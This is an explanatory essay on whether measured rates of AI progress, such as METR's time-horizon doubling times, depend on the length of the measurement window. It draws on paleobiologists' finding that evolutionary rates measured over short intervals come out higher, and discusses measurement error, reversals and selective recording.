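# Does the measured rate of AI progress depend on the time window?

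## What is a rate of AI progress, and what is a time window?

A rate of AI progress is the change in some quantity, such as the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, divided by the time the change took. Measuring a rate requires choosing a time window, which is the period from the first observation to the last. Paleobiologists, who measure rates of change in fossils, call this period the interval.

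In the best-known record of AI capability, the measured rate of progress depends on the time window. METR, a research non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that each model can complete half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length doubles every 196 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019 (METR rounds this to seven months). It doubles every 131 days among models from 2023 onward, and every 89 days among models from 2024 onward.

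AI progress may have sped up around 2023 or 2024, or short windows may tend to give high rates whatever the underlying process is doing, as the paleontologist Philip Gingerich found in 1983 for rates of evolution. Both could be true. The distinction matters for forecasting. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January 2026 the long-run trend implied that by the end of the year the best model would handle tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours. It was unclear whether the recent doubling time was shorter than the long-run one, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours.

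### Log scales, doubling times and annualised rates

Many quantities in this field grow by multiplication. A model that moves from two-minute tasks to four-minute tasks has doubled the length of task it can complete, and so has one that moves from two hours to four, although the first gained two minutes and the second gained 120. A logarithmic (log) scale places equal ratios at equal distances, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the rate.

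The doubling time expresses the same slope in a more familiar form. If a quantity grows from q₀ to q₁ in t months, it has gone through log₂(q₁/q₀) doublings, and the doubling time is

d = t / log₂(q₁/q₀).

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. With a doubling time of seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. With a doubling time of four months, it grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. Calling one trend "twice as fast" as another is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the slope on a logarithmic scale or to the yearly growth factor. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the slope 1.75 times as steep but multiplies the yearly growth factor by almost 2.5. The comparisons of rates below use the slope.

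A log scale also keeps the slope the same when every measurement is too high by the same factor, because the whole line shifts upward. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found something close to this. A systematic error in the human working times could move METR's estimates for individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would occur if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks.

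An annualised rate is the growth a full year would bring if the pace of a shorter period continued. Figures in Cotra's essay give an extreme example. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could do tasks of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. That is 2.4-fold growth in a period that fits 4.8 times into a year, so the annualised growth is 2.4 to the power 4.8, or about 67-fold, though nobody observed that much growth over a year. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and annualising its two ends gives anything from 1.3-fold to more than 200,000-fold.

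### Joining the endpoints or fitting a line

There are two common ways to calculate a rate from a window. The simpler one uses only the first and last observations. The other fits a straight line to all the points on a log scale, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

The two methods can give different results on the same data. The table lists six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with METR's estimates on its current set of tasks.

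| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 |

The rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes in 986 days is 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings, so the two endpoints alone give a doubling time of 151 days. A least-squares line through all six points gives 137 days, fairly close to the 131 days METR gets from a larger set of models.

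The endpoint method depends heavily on two observations, and either may be wrong. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Replacing the 320-minute estimate with the low value gives an endpoint doubling time of 176 days, while the high value gives 128. The doubling time from the fitted line varies less, from 146 days to 126, because the fit also uses five other points.

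Fitting a line does not remove the effect of the window's start date. If the window opens in November 2023 instead of March, it loses only one model, and the task length at its start hardly changes because the two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same task length. But the window no longer includes eight months of almost no progress, so the doubling time falls to 116 days when calculated from the endpoints and 112 days when calculated from the fitted line. A fitted slope also treats a bent path as straight, so it can be a good average for the window but a poor description of any part of it.

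### What the measures record

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. It describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in 30 minutes and another in two hours give a task length of one hour. When a task yields no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite.

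Each AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here α is the model's overall strength, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and unlike most paid work, they are self-contained and can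 be scored automatically.

Release dates play no part in estimating the time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the roughly straight line on METR's chart is an empirical finding. But equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, the curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. They estimate that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The models in the table crossed most of that range somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a window that covers those years includes some easier doublings.

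The measure also has a ceiling, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures progress using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor guide to a long trend because weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The published ECI combines 41 benchmarks, relying on models that have taken more than one of them. If some models have taken both an easy test and a middling one, and others have taken both the middling test and a hard one, the shared results determine how far apart the three tests are in difficulty, and every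 model can be placed on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the underlying formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α (unrelated to METR's α) the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that level. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, so a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, again without release dates.

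The ECI scale has no natural zero, so a doubling of the ECI is meaningless, and its rate is measured in points per year, with no logarithm. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ECI gains can be roughly converted into growth in time horizons. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, which uses much smaller numbers, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The conversion they fitted equates this with time horizons growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months.

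Other measures concern what goes into a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reach a given level of capability with less training compute. Compute and methods tend to improve together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability extra compute brings by comparing models within families that share a training recipe and differ only in compute. They credited the remaining improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the required compute fell sixfold each year, but the plausible range ran from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

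Most of these trends follow frontier models, which were among the most capable when they were released. Ho and colleagues use a stricter rule and keep only models that raised the best score at release. This excludes Claude Opus 4, which had a time horizon of 101 minutes in May 2025, because o3 had reached 121 minutes a month earlier. Without a frontier filter, a cheap, small model that is weaker than last year's best could look like a loss of progress. But the filter also makes the record depend on which models were tested, and METR warns that its published estimates do not include all of the most capable models.

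### Length, position and instrument

Two measured rates of AI progress may differ because their time windows have different lengths, because the windows fall at different points in history, or because the measuring instruments are different. These causes are easy to confuse.

Two time windows can cover different dates but have roughly the same length. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. Both windows are short, so a general tendency for short windows to show faster progress would not by itself explain the difference, although noise might.

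Changing the tasks can change the measured rate even when the time window stays fixed. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves had not changed. On the new tasks, the two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. (METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two sets of models do not match exactly.) The 196-day doubling time for the full record mixes results from the old and new tasks, because the values for its three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, still come from the old tasks.

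Length is the hardest of the three to isolate. METR's windows cover the full record, 2023 onward and 2024 onward, and all end at the same recent models, so each shorter window also covers a later period. The doubling time would fall from one window to the next if progress had really accelerated, but also if short windows tended to overestimate the rate.

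## What did paleobiologists find when they compared rates of evolution?

Paleobiologists had the same trouble separating the effect of an interval's length from the effect of its position in time. Their shortest intervals came mostly from living animals and their longest from fossils, so the short intervals were usually also the recent ones. But the fossil record also includes short intervals from the distant past, and those show high rates too.

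### Darwins and haldanes

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit for rates of evolution in 1949. One darwin is an increase or decrease in size by a factor of e (about 2.718) per million years. For a trait that goes from x₁ to x₂ in t million years,

rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / t.

A tooth that lengthens from 10 to 12.2 millimetres in five million years evolves at about 4% per million years, or ln(1.22)/5 = 0.04 darwins. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) reports that Haldane found roughly this rate in horses over intervals of 5 to 14 million years.

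The darwin is a slope on a log scale, so it converts into a doubling time. A trait that grows at one darwin doubles every 693,000 years, and one that grows at 0.04 darwins doubles every 17 million years. Like an annualised rate, a rate in darwins extends the observed pace over a longer period. For ten years of observations, that period is a million years, which is a 100,000-fold extrapolation.

Haldane himself thought that generations were a more suitable measure of time if evolution depends on selection. He also saw a case for measuring change against the variation within a population, which is the raw material for selection. In 1993 Gingerich combined these two ideas in a unit he called the haldane, which is a change of one standard deviation per generation. (The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around the average.) The formula is

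rate in haldanes = (ȳ₂ − ȳ₁) / (s × I),

where ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are the averages of the logged measurements in the two samples, s is their standard deviation and I is the number of generations between them. Gingerich gives human height as an example. His students were on average about a centimetre taller than his own generation, which moves the average from 5.140 to 5.145 on a natural-log scale. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and an interval of one generation, the rate is 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 haldanes. He does not claim that the change is genetic, since better nutrition could explain it.

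The same change in height looks much faster in darwins. If a generation lasts 25 years, the rate is 200 darwins, or 5,000 times the rate in Haldane's horses. *Rapid evolution in response to introduced predators I* (Fisk, Latta and colleagues, 2007) reports rates in both units for water fleas in Californian mountain lakes where people had introduced fish. Traits related to size shrank by up to 13%, and the fastest rates reached 4,238 darwins, or 0.036 haldanes.

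Another drawback of darwins is that they depend on whether a researcher measures length or weight. If an animal grows without changing shape, its weight increases as the cube of its length, so the rate in darwins is three times as high for weight as for length. The standard deviation of the logged weights is also three times as large, so the rate in haldanes stays the same.

### Gingerich's comparison

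In a 1983 study in *Science*, Gingerich collected rates of evolution from many sources and plotted each one against the interval over which it had been measured. The lecture notes *Macroevolution* (2013) list four kinds of source: selection experiments, in which researchers choose which animals breed in each generation; colonisations, in which a species reaches a new place and adapts to it; changes since the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago; and long-term changes in the older fossil record.

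The rates fell steadily as the time intervals lengthened. In Gingerich's data, this pattern spanned seven orders of magnitude of time, according to a review of the field by Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*.

The table shows how much rates of evolution differ in a few cases from the literature. The figures for guppies and for major fossil trends come from *The Paradox of the Visibly Irrelevant*, by the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In 1981, the biologist David Reznick moved some of the guppies, which lived in Trinidad, from pools with many predators to waters with few. The last column gives the time a trait would take to double at each rate.

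| Case | Interval | Rate (darwins) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppies moved to safer waters | about 4 to 11 years | 3,700 to 45,000 | 190 to 15 years |
| Human height | one generation (taken as 25 years) | 200 | 3,500 years |
| Major trends in the fossil record | usually millions of years | 0.1 to 1.0 | 7 million to 700,000 years |
| Haldane's horses | 5 to 14 million years | 0.04 | 17 million years |

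Gingerich later fitted the inverse relation to fossils alone. Gingerich (2019), in *Phenotypic Change in the Fossil Record*, analysed 34 studies and obtained the line

log₁₀(rate) = −0.895 × log₁₀(interval) − 0.615,

with rates in haldanes and intervals in generations. The slope of −0.895 means that when the interval becomes ten times as long, the typical rate becomes about 7.9 times as low. On this line the rate is 0.24 standard deviations per generation over a single generation, 0.0005 over a thousand generations and 0.000001 over a million.

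Multiplying each rate by its interval gives the net change, which grows very little with time. It is 0.24 standard deviations after one generation, 0.5 after a thousand and about one after a million. If net change did not grow, the slope of log rate against log interval would be −1. The slope for the fossil data is close to that, and differences in interval length account for 84% of the variance in the rates.

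Gingerich therefore concludes that researchers must scale rates for the interval of measurement before comparing those from fossils with those from living populations. Stockwell, Hendry and Kinnison (2003) similarly advise conservation biologists to call evolution fast or slow only relative to that interval.

Following the advice can reverse a ranking of rates. Human height changed at 0.1 haldanes, five times the rate of 0.02 that *Metabolic rate evolves rapidly and in parallel with the pace of life* gives for guppy metabolism. But the height figure covers one generation and the guppy figure covers about 61. Gingerich's fossil line gives a typical rate of 0.24 haldanes for one generation and 0.006 for 61. By that standard, height changed more slowly than usual for its interval, while guppy metabolism evolved about three times as fast as usual.

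### Why the comparison mattered

Biologists have long argued about whether the small changes observed within a species are enough to explain the large changes in the fossil record. Measuring rates of evolution seemed a good way to settle this. If living populations had evolved too slowly, some additional process would have been needed to explain the fossil record.

The rates in living populations were far higher than needed to explain the trends in the fossil record. By Gould's figures, the guppies evolved 3,700 to 450,000 times as fast as the major fossil trends. Reznick's estimate was higher, at roughly 10,000 to 10 million times. It would be naive to conclude from these figures that living species evolve thousands of times faster than extinct ones did.

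Reznick and his colleagues took the high rates as part of the evidence that natural selection can explain the changes seen in fossils. Gould accepted their measurements but objected to the extrapolation. Even at the lowest of the guppy rates, a trait would double more than 50 times in 10,000 years, and nothing in the fossil record resembles that. He argued that any change large enough to detect within a few years must be "too fast to matter in the long run". He thought most such changes are temporary adaptations in small populations that later die out or merge back into the rest of the species.

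Gould's essay also describes an experiment in which the pace of evolution changed. The biologists Richard Lenski and Michael Travisano followed 12 laboratory populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* for 10,000 generations. Average cell size rose rapidly for about the first 2,000 generations and hardly changed over the last 5,000. A researcher who stopped after 2,000 generations would have reported a much higher rate than one who measured all 10,000.

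Adjusting for the time interval removes most of the apparent conflict between the rates measured in living and fossil species. When Gingerich extended the line from his fossil studies down to a single generation, the result agreed with rates measured directly in selection experiments and in the field. Fossil lineages may therefore have changed about as fast from one generation to the next as living ones do, but little of that change added up over time. Gingerich and Gould largely agree that fossil lineages usually show stasis, or fluctuation without lasting change.

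### The same pattern in other rates

Later compilations of trait data confirmed Gingerich's finding. In *The pace of modern life II*, Kinnison and Hendry (2001) assembled 2,649 rates in darwins and 2,151 in haldanes from 30 animal species, all measured in nature over recent times. According to Harmon and colleagues, Kinnison and Hendry combined such recent rates with Gingerich's and again found lower rates over longer intervals. In randomisation tests, the decline was steeper than estimation errors would produce. But the compilations are not fully independent, because researchers kept reusing Gingerich's 1983 data and adding to them.

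In 2011 Josef Uyeda and colleagues published a much larger compilation of data on body-size evolution. They found that related populations or species that had separated less than a million years ago differed in size by about the same amount, however long they had been apart. Larger differences built up only after a million years. If the typical difference after a million years is the same as after a thousand, the rate over the longer interval is a thousand times lower.

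The pattern also appears in diversification rates, not just in bodily traits. A diversification rate is the rate at which new species or larger groups appear, minus the rate at which they go extinct. Harmon and colleagues report that these rates are highest in young groups, both in evolutionary trees reconstructed from DNA and in fossil genera. One proposed explanation for the result in trees was that researchers may have underestimated the ages of young groups because they sampled too few genomes. That could not explain the result in fossil genera, because their ages do not come from DNA.

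Rates of molecular evolution, which measure how quickly changes accumulate in DNA sequences, are also higher between lineages that separated recently. They fall as the time since separation increases but seem to level off after about two million years, whereas the rates for traits and diversification keep falling over longer intervals. Harmon and colleagues point out that critics dispute the cause of the molecular pattern, not its existence. Part of the cause may be that comparisons of recently separated lineages include mutations that natural selection has not yet removed.

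Geologists see the same pattern in sediment. In 1981 Peter Sadler showed that layers of mud and sand appear to accumulate faster when measured over a shorter time. Longer intervals include more periods when nothing settled or when erosion removed earlier deposits. Sediment can accumulate without organisms, so genetics and natural selection can't explain the pattern in this case.

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six datasets that biologists had used to argue that the pattern is universal. The largest held 5,392 records of body-size change in vertebrates. Others covered secondary sexual traits, fossil genera, evolutionary trees and changes within a single generation, many of them caused by fishing. In all six, the rate fell as the time interval grew. But when De Lisle and Svensson plotted the amount of change without dividing by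 time, the results varied. Sexual traits and changes within a generation showed no significant relation to time, while one measure of diversification increased with time.

They found that differences in interval length alone explained more than 99% of the variation in the relationships between rate and time. In their view, plotting a ratio against its own denominator almost inevitably produces a declining rate, so the decline by itself is little evidence about biology. This is a serious objection to some interpretations of the pattern, but it makes Gingerich's warning about unscaled comparisons more important.

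### Is evolution speeding up?

A simpler explanation for high rates over short intervals is that evolution has accelerated. Most very short intervals come from the present or the recent past, when scientists have been able to watch evolution happen. Humans have also changed the environments of many species, for example by fishing, farming and introducing predators.

If short intervals had high rates because evolution sped up toward the present, a short interval in the distant past should have a low rate, like the long intervals around it. If the length of the interval matters, the rate should be high whenever the interval occurred. Harmon and colleagues report that high rates are common over short intervals, whether or not those intervals are close to the present. The pattern appears in purely fossil data for both traits and diversification.

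On Gingerich's line, which is based only on fossil studies, the typical rate of evolution over a thousand generations is about 480 times the rate over a million generations.

Harmon and colleagues also consider acceleration implausible. Human influence varies from place to place and is mostly recent, so it could raise rates in particular species today but would not produce a similar decline across so many groups and over such long stretches of time. The idea that evolution speeds up as the number of species grows has the same problem, since diversity also varies from place to place.

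The fossil test is less complete for molecular evolution, because the purely fossil evidence the review cites concerns traits and diversification. The test also does not rule out a real acceleration in recent decades, and Harmon and colleagues accept that humans are changing some evolutionary processes. Researchers would have to compare present and past rates over intervals of similar length to detect such an acceleration. Comparing ten years of guppy evolution with ten million years of horse evolution cannot reveal it, because the guppies would probably appear to evolve faster even if evolution had not sped up.

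## Why do short intervals give higher rates of evolution?

High rates also appear over short intervals in the distant past, so evolution speeding up toward the present cannot be the main explanation. Paleobiologists call the dependence of measured rates on interval length "temporal scaling." It is partly arithmetic, because a rate is the amount of change divided by the length of the interval. But how steeply rates fall as intervals lengthen depends on how change builds up over time, measurement error, and which changes researchers record.

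### Dividing change by time

Suppose that the amount of change d grows as a power b of the interval t, so that d = k × t^b for some constant k. Dividing by t gives the rate:

rate = d / t = k × t^(b − 1).

On log axes, change plotted against interval is then a straight line with slope b, and rate plotted against interval is a straight line with slope b − 1. If b is 1, the rate is the same over every interval. If b is less than 1, the rate falls as the interval lengthens. With b = ½, for example, an interval 100 times as long brings only ten times as much change, so the rate is a tenth as high.

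The relation between the two slopes holds even though real data never lie exactly on a line. De Lisle and Svensson derive it from the identity log(d/t) = log d − log t. The least-squares slope for the logged rates is always the least-squares slope for the logged changes minus one, so the two plots contain the same information. Gingerich's slope of −0.895 for fossil rates means that net change grew as the interval to the power 0.105, or by about 27% for each tenfold increase in time.

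A rate can rise with the interval only if b is greater than 1, meaning that change accelerates. Few models of evolution predict this. Runaway sexual selection does, because a trait and the other sex's preference for it reinforce each other, but De Lisle and Svensson suspect that such processes soon reach an equilibrium and could not continue over millions of years. Biologists should therefore expect some decline in rates over longer intervals, even before looking at any data.

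### Trends, random walks and stasis

Gingerich's *Temporal Scaling and Evolutionary Mode* (2019) uses three reference slopes for rate against interval: 0 for a directional trend, −½ for a random walk and −1 for stasis. The table gives a worked example of each for a trait that typically changes by 0.1 standard deviations in one generation.

| Process | Net change after 1, 4 and 100 generations | Rate per generation over 1, 4 and 100 generations | Slope of rate |
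|---|---|---|---|
| Directional trend | 0.1, 0.4, 10 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| Random walk | 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 | −½ |
| Stasis | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.025, 0.001 | −1 |

In the trend, 100 equal steps in the same direction add up to 10 standard deviations.

In the random walk, each step is as likely to go up as down. The variances of independent steps add, so after n steps the variance is n times that of one step, and the typical (root mean square) distance from the start is √n times the step size. After 100 generations, that distance is ten steps, or one standard deviation. The steps stay the same size throughout, so evolution has not slowed down. The rate measured over 100 generations is a tenth of the rate measured over one generation only because most of the steps cancel out.

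In stasis, two samples taken 100 generations apart differ no more than two taken one generation apart. The rate measured over 100 generations is 100 times lower because the same difference is divided by 100 times as many generations.

The three processes give the same rate over a single generation, so that rate can't be used to tell them apart. The slope over many intervals is more informative, but it doesn't identify the process. De Lisle and Svensson simulated lineages that changed by genetic drift, which is random change in a population's genes from one generation to the next, and obtained a slope of −½. When they added natural selection toward a fixed optimum, the slope approached −1, but only if selection was strong and the population had plenty of genetic variation. When they let the optimum vary, the slope changed dramatically, and in some of those simulations it was the same as for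 drift alone.

Directional evolution also did not always give the reference slope of 0, even though the trait moved in one direction in every case. Under constant selection, the rate was the same over every interval. But when the optimum jumped by five standard deviations at the start, the population evolved quickly at first and then slowed as it adapted, so short intervals gave the highest rates. When the optimum instead moved away steadily by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, the population started slowly and sped up as it fell behind, so the rate rose with the interval until the lag stopped growing.

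### Reversals and the absolute size of change

The slope of −½ for a random walk depends on using the absolute size of the change and ignoring its direction, as studies of temporal scaling do. Log axes require this, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

A trait might rise by 0.3 standard deviations in one generation and fall by 0.2 in the next. Its net gain is then 0.1 over two generations, or 0.05 per generation. The two single-generation rates, +0.3 and −0.2, also average 0.05 if the researcher keeps the signs. If the researcher drops the signs, the rates average 0.25, five times the rate over both generations.

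However a trait changes over a period, if a researcher divides the period into consecutive intervals of equal length, the signed rates for the intervals average to the signed rate for the whole period. The absolute rates average to more than the absolute rate for the whole period if the trait rises over some intervals and falls over others, and to the same rate otherwise. Shorter intervals separate more of the rises from the falls, so they give higher absolute rates.

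In a random walk, signed rates average zero over intervals of any length, but they vary more over short intervals. On a plot of absolute rates, this greater variation appears as a higher typical rate. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that populations advance faster over short intervals.

Reversals matter outside biology too. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 absolute rates of cultural change with 503 rates from biology. It says researchers have given two main reasons for temporal scaling, which are that the interval is in the denominator of the rate and that change can reverse direction. The longer the interval, the more likely the net rate averages over several different rates and changes of direction.

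Absolute values also create a problem when there is no change, because zero has no logarithm either. Rolland, Henao-Diaz and colleagues removed the rates of zero from a log plot of trait evolution in *Conceptual and empirical bridges between micro- and macroevolution* (2023). This is normal practice and may have made little difference there, but it excludes the slowest cases.

### Measurement error

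Suppose that two samples have true trait values x₁ and x₂, and that the researcher measures them with errors ε₁ and ε₂. The measured rate is then

|(x₂ − x₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)| / (t₂ − t₁).

The errors depend on things like the precision of the ruler and the number of specimens, not on how much time separates the samples. As the interval shrinks, the true change usually shrinks too, but the error stays about the same size. Because the rate is the change divided by the interval, the error in the rate grows without limit as the interval gets shorter.

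Measurement error can enormously inflate rates measured over short intervals. If horse teeth lengthen at Haldane's 0.04 darwins and a researcher measures each sample with a typical error of 1%, the difference between two measurements has a typical error of about 1.4%. Over five million years, the teeth change by 0.2 on a natural-log scale, and the error adds or subtracts only about 0.003 darwins. Over ten years, the teeth hardly change, but dividing the same error by ten years gives a spurious rate of about 1,400 darwins, seven times the rate for human height.

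O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that errors like these produce nearly all of the observed pattern. They analysed five datasets: changes in mitochondrial DNA, Gingerich's 1983 rates (which they had to read off his published plot), Uyeda's body-size data, the rates at which new species form in evolutionary trees, and recent rates of extinction. To each they fitted the model

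rate = h/t + m × t + b.

The term h/t is a fixed amount of error divided by the interval. The constant b is an underlying rate that does not depend on the interval, and m lets the underlying rate rise or fall steadily as the interval lengthens.

In all five datasets, the best model had a positive h. The h/t term made up most of the predicted rate over short intervals, and the other terms mattered only over long ones. As a control, O'Meara and Beaulieu simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees in which species split at a constant rate and the data contained no errors. The constant term dominated in these trees, as expected.

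They also tested what would happen if the amount of change were unrelated to time. They separated each rate into an amount of change and an interval, reassigned the changes to the intervals at random, and recalculated the rates. The test follows a story the statistician Karl Pearson told in 1897, in which an imp shuffles bones between skeletons. A biologist who doesn't know this divides the lengths of two leg bones by the length of an arm bone and finds that the two ratios are highly correlated. They are correlated despite the shuffling because they share a denominator.

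In the body-size data, which had 5,886 observations, the model explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. When O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted it to shuffled data and used the result to predict the real rates, it still explained 85.6% on average. In the DNA data, the model fitted to shuffled data explained substantially less of the variation, but still a fair amount.

The high percentages are to be expected, because intervals that range from a few generations to millions of years vary far more than the changes do and so account for most of the variation in rates. If the logged intervals (base 10) have a standard deviation of 2 and the logged changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the intervals explain 2² / (2² + 0.5²), or 94%, of the variance in logged rates, even when the changes are unrelated to the intervals.

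The shuffling test is good evidence that the amount of change has little to do with the interval over most of the range, but weaker evidence that the change is error. Populations in real stasis would give the same result, and the h/t term would fit them just as well, because they differ about as much after ten generations as after 10,000. O'Meara and Beaulieu looked for noise more directly by comparing rates measured over the same length of time. The body-size data contain two or more such rates for 653 intervals, and those rates typically varied by 59% of their average. But different lineages can evolve at different rates, and O'Meara and Beaulieu acknowledge that the figure does not separate measurement error from natural variation.

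A rough calculation suggests that sampling error could account for much of the change measured over the shortest intervals, but only a small part of the change over the longest. If a paleontologist averages 30 specimens in each of two samples, chance differences between specimens will typically make the averages differ by √(2/30), or 0.26 standard deviations, even if the population has not changed. Gingerich's fossil line gives about the same net change over one generation, 0.24 standard deviations. Over a million generations it gives about one standard deviation, four times as much as chance would typically produce in samples of that size.

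Errors in dating can also raise measured rates. Suppose that a trait changes by 0.1 standard deviations in ten generations, and that a researcher is equally likely to estimate the interval as five generations or 15. The two possible rates, 0.02 and 0.0067 standard deviations per generation, average 0.0133. This is a third more than the true rate of 0.01, because underestimating the interval raises the rate by more than overestimating it lowers it. An error of five generations in an interval of 1,000 would hardly change the rate. Harmon and colleagues expect misleading patterns particularly when researchers know the amount of change more accurately than the time it took.

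Comparing intervals of the same length avoids much of the trouble, because an error of a given size then affects every rate similarly. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that used rolling 100-year windows and found, contrary to expectation, that the rate was not highest at the present.

### Which changes researchers record

In a 1984 reply to Gingerich in *Science*, Gould called the smooth curve of evolutionary rates "a psychological and mathematical artifact". The mathematical part comes from dividing by time, and the psychological part from which changes researchers think are worth measuring. Researchers seldom notice or report very small changes over short intervals, and they seldom measure very large changes over long intervals because the two forms no longer seem comparable. O'Meara and Beaulieu give the example of a researcher who might compare the body lengths of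 two dinosaur species but would not compare a dinosaur with a tree.

These limits could produce a steep decline in rates by themselves. Suppose that researchers record only changes between 5% and tenfold, whatever the interval. A 5% change over ten years is a rate of about 4,900 darwins, so that would be the slowest ten-year rate in the data. The fastest ten-million-year rate would be only 0.23 darwins, from a tenfold change. Every recorded ten-year rate would then be at least 20,000 times as high as any recorded ten-million-year rate, however the animals had evolved. I made up these limits for illustration, but the gap they produce is similar in size to the one between Reznick's guppies and the major fossil trends.

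The lower limit is also the basis of Gould's later argument that visible change is too fast to matter in the long run. A population that changed at a typical fossil rate for a decade would appear unchanged.

Rates of diversification have a similar problem, because researchers rarely study groups with very few species. Suppose a group starts with two species, and each species splits at a constant rate of 0.1 per million years, or roughly a 10% chance every million years. After one million years, about 82% of groups still have two species, so their measured growth rate is zero. A group that has grown to three has a measured rate of ln(3/2), or about 0.41 per million years. If researchers leave out the groups that have not grown, every rate they record is at least four times the true one. Over 50 million years, almost every group would have grown, so leaving out the smallest would make little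 difference.

However, selective recording cannot fully explain the decline for bodily traits, because researchers also find the decline within single fossil lineages. There they can compare every sample with every other sample instead of picking pairs that changed by an interesting amount, so stasis, reversals or measurement error must cause most of the decline within a lineage.

### How much of the pattern is biological?

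The table gives the slopes that De Lisle and Svensson found in their six datasets. The last column adds one to each, which gives the slope for the amount of change. This slope shows how much change builds up as the interval lengthens, which is more useful to know than whether rates decline. It is approximate for the evolutionary trees, because biologists estimated some of those rates with statistical models rather than by dividing change by time.

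| Dataset | Records | Slope of rate | Implied slope of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | 5,392 | −1.02 | −0.02 |
| Secondary sexual traits | 23 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| Fossil genera | 90 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Evolutionary trees, smaller set | 114 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| Evolutionary trees, larger set | 434 | −1.04 | −0.04 |
| Change within one generation | 302 | −0.83 | 0.17 |

Rates decline in every dataset, but for different reasons. Fossil groups accumulate new genera over time, but somewhat less than proportionally. In the body-size data, change hardly accumulates across the dataset as a whole and begins to increase only after a breakpoint at about 72,000 years. The slope for sexual traits appears steeper than −1, but it is based on 23 records spanning three to 26 generations, and its confidence interval, −1.83 to −0.79, includes −1.

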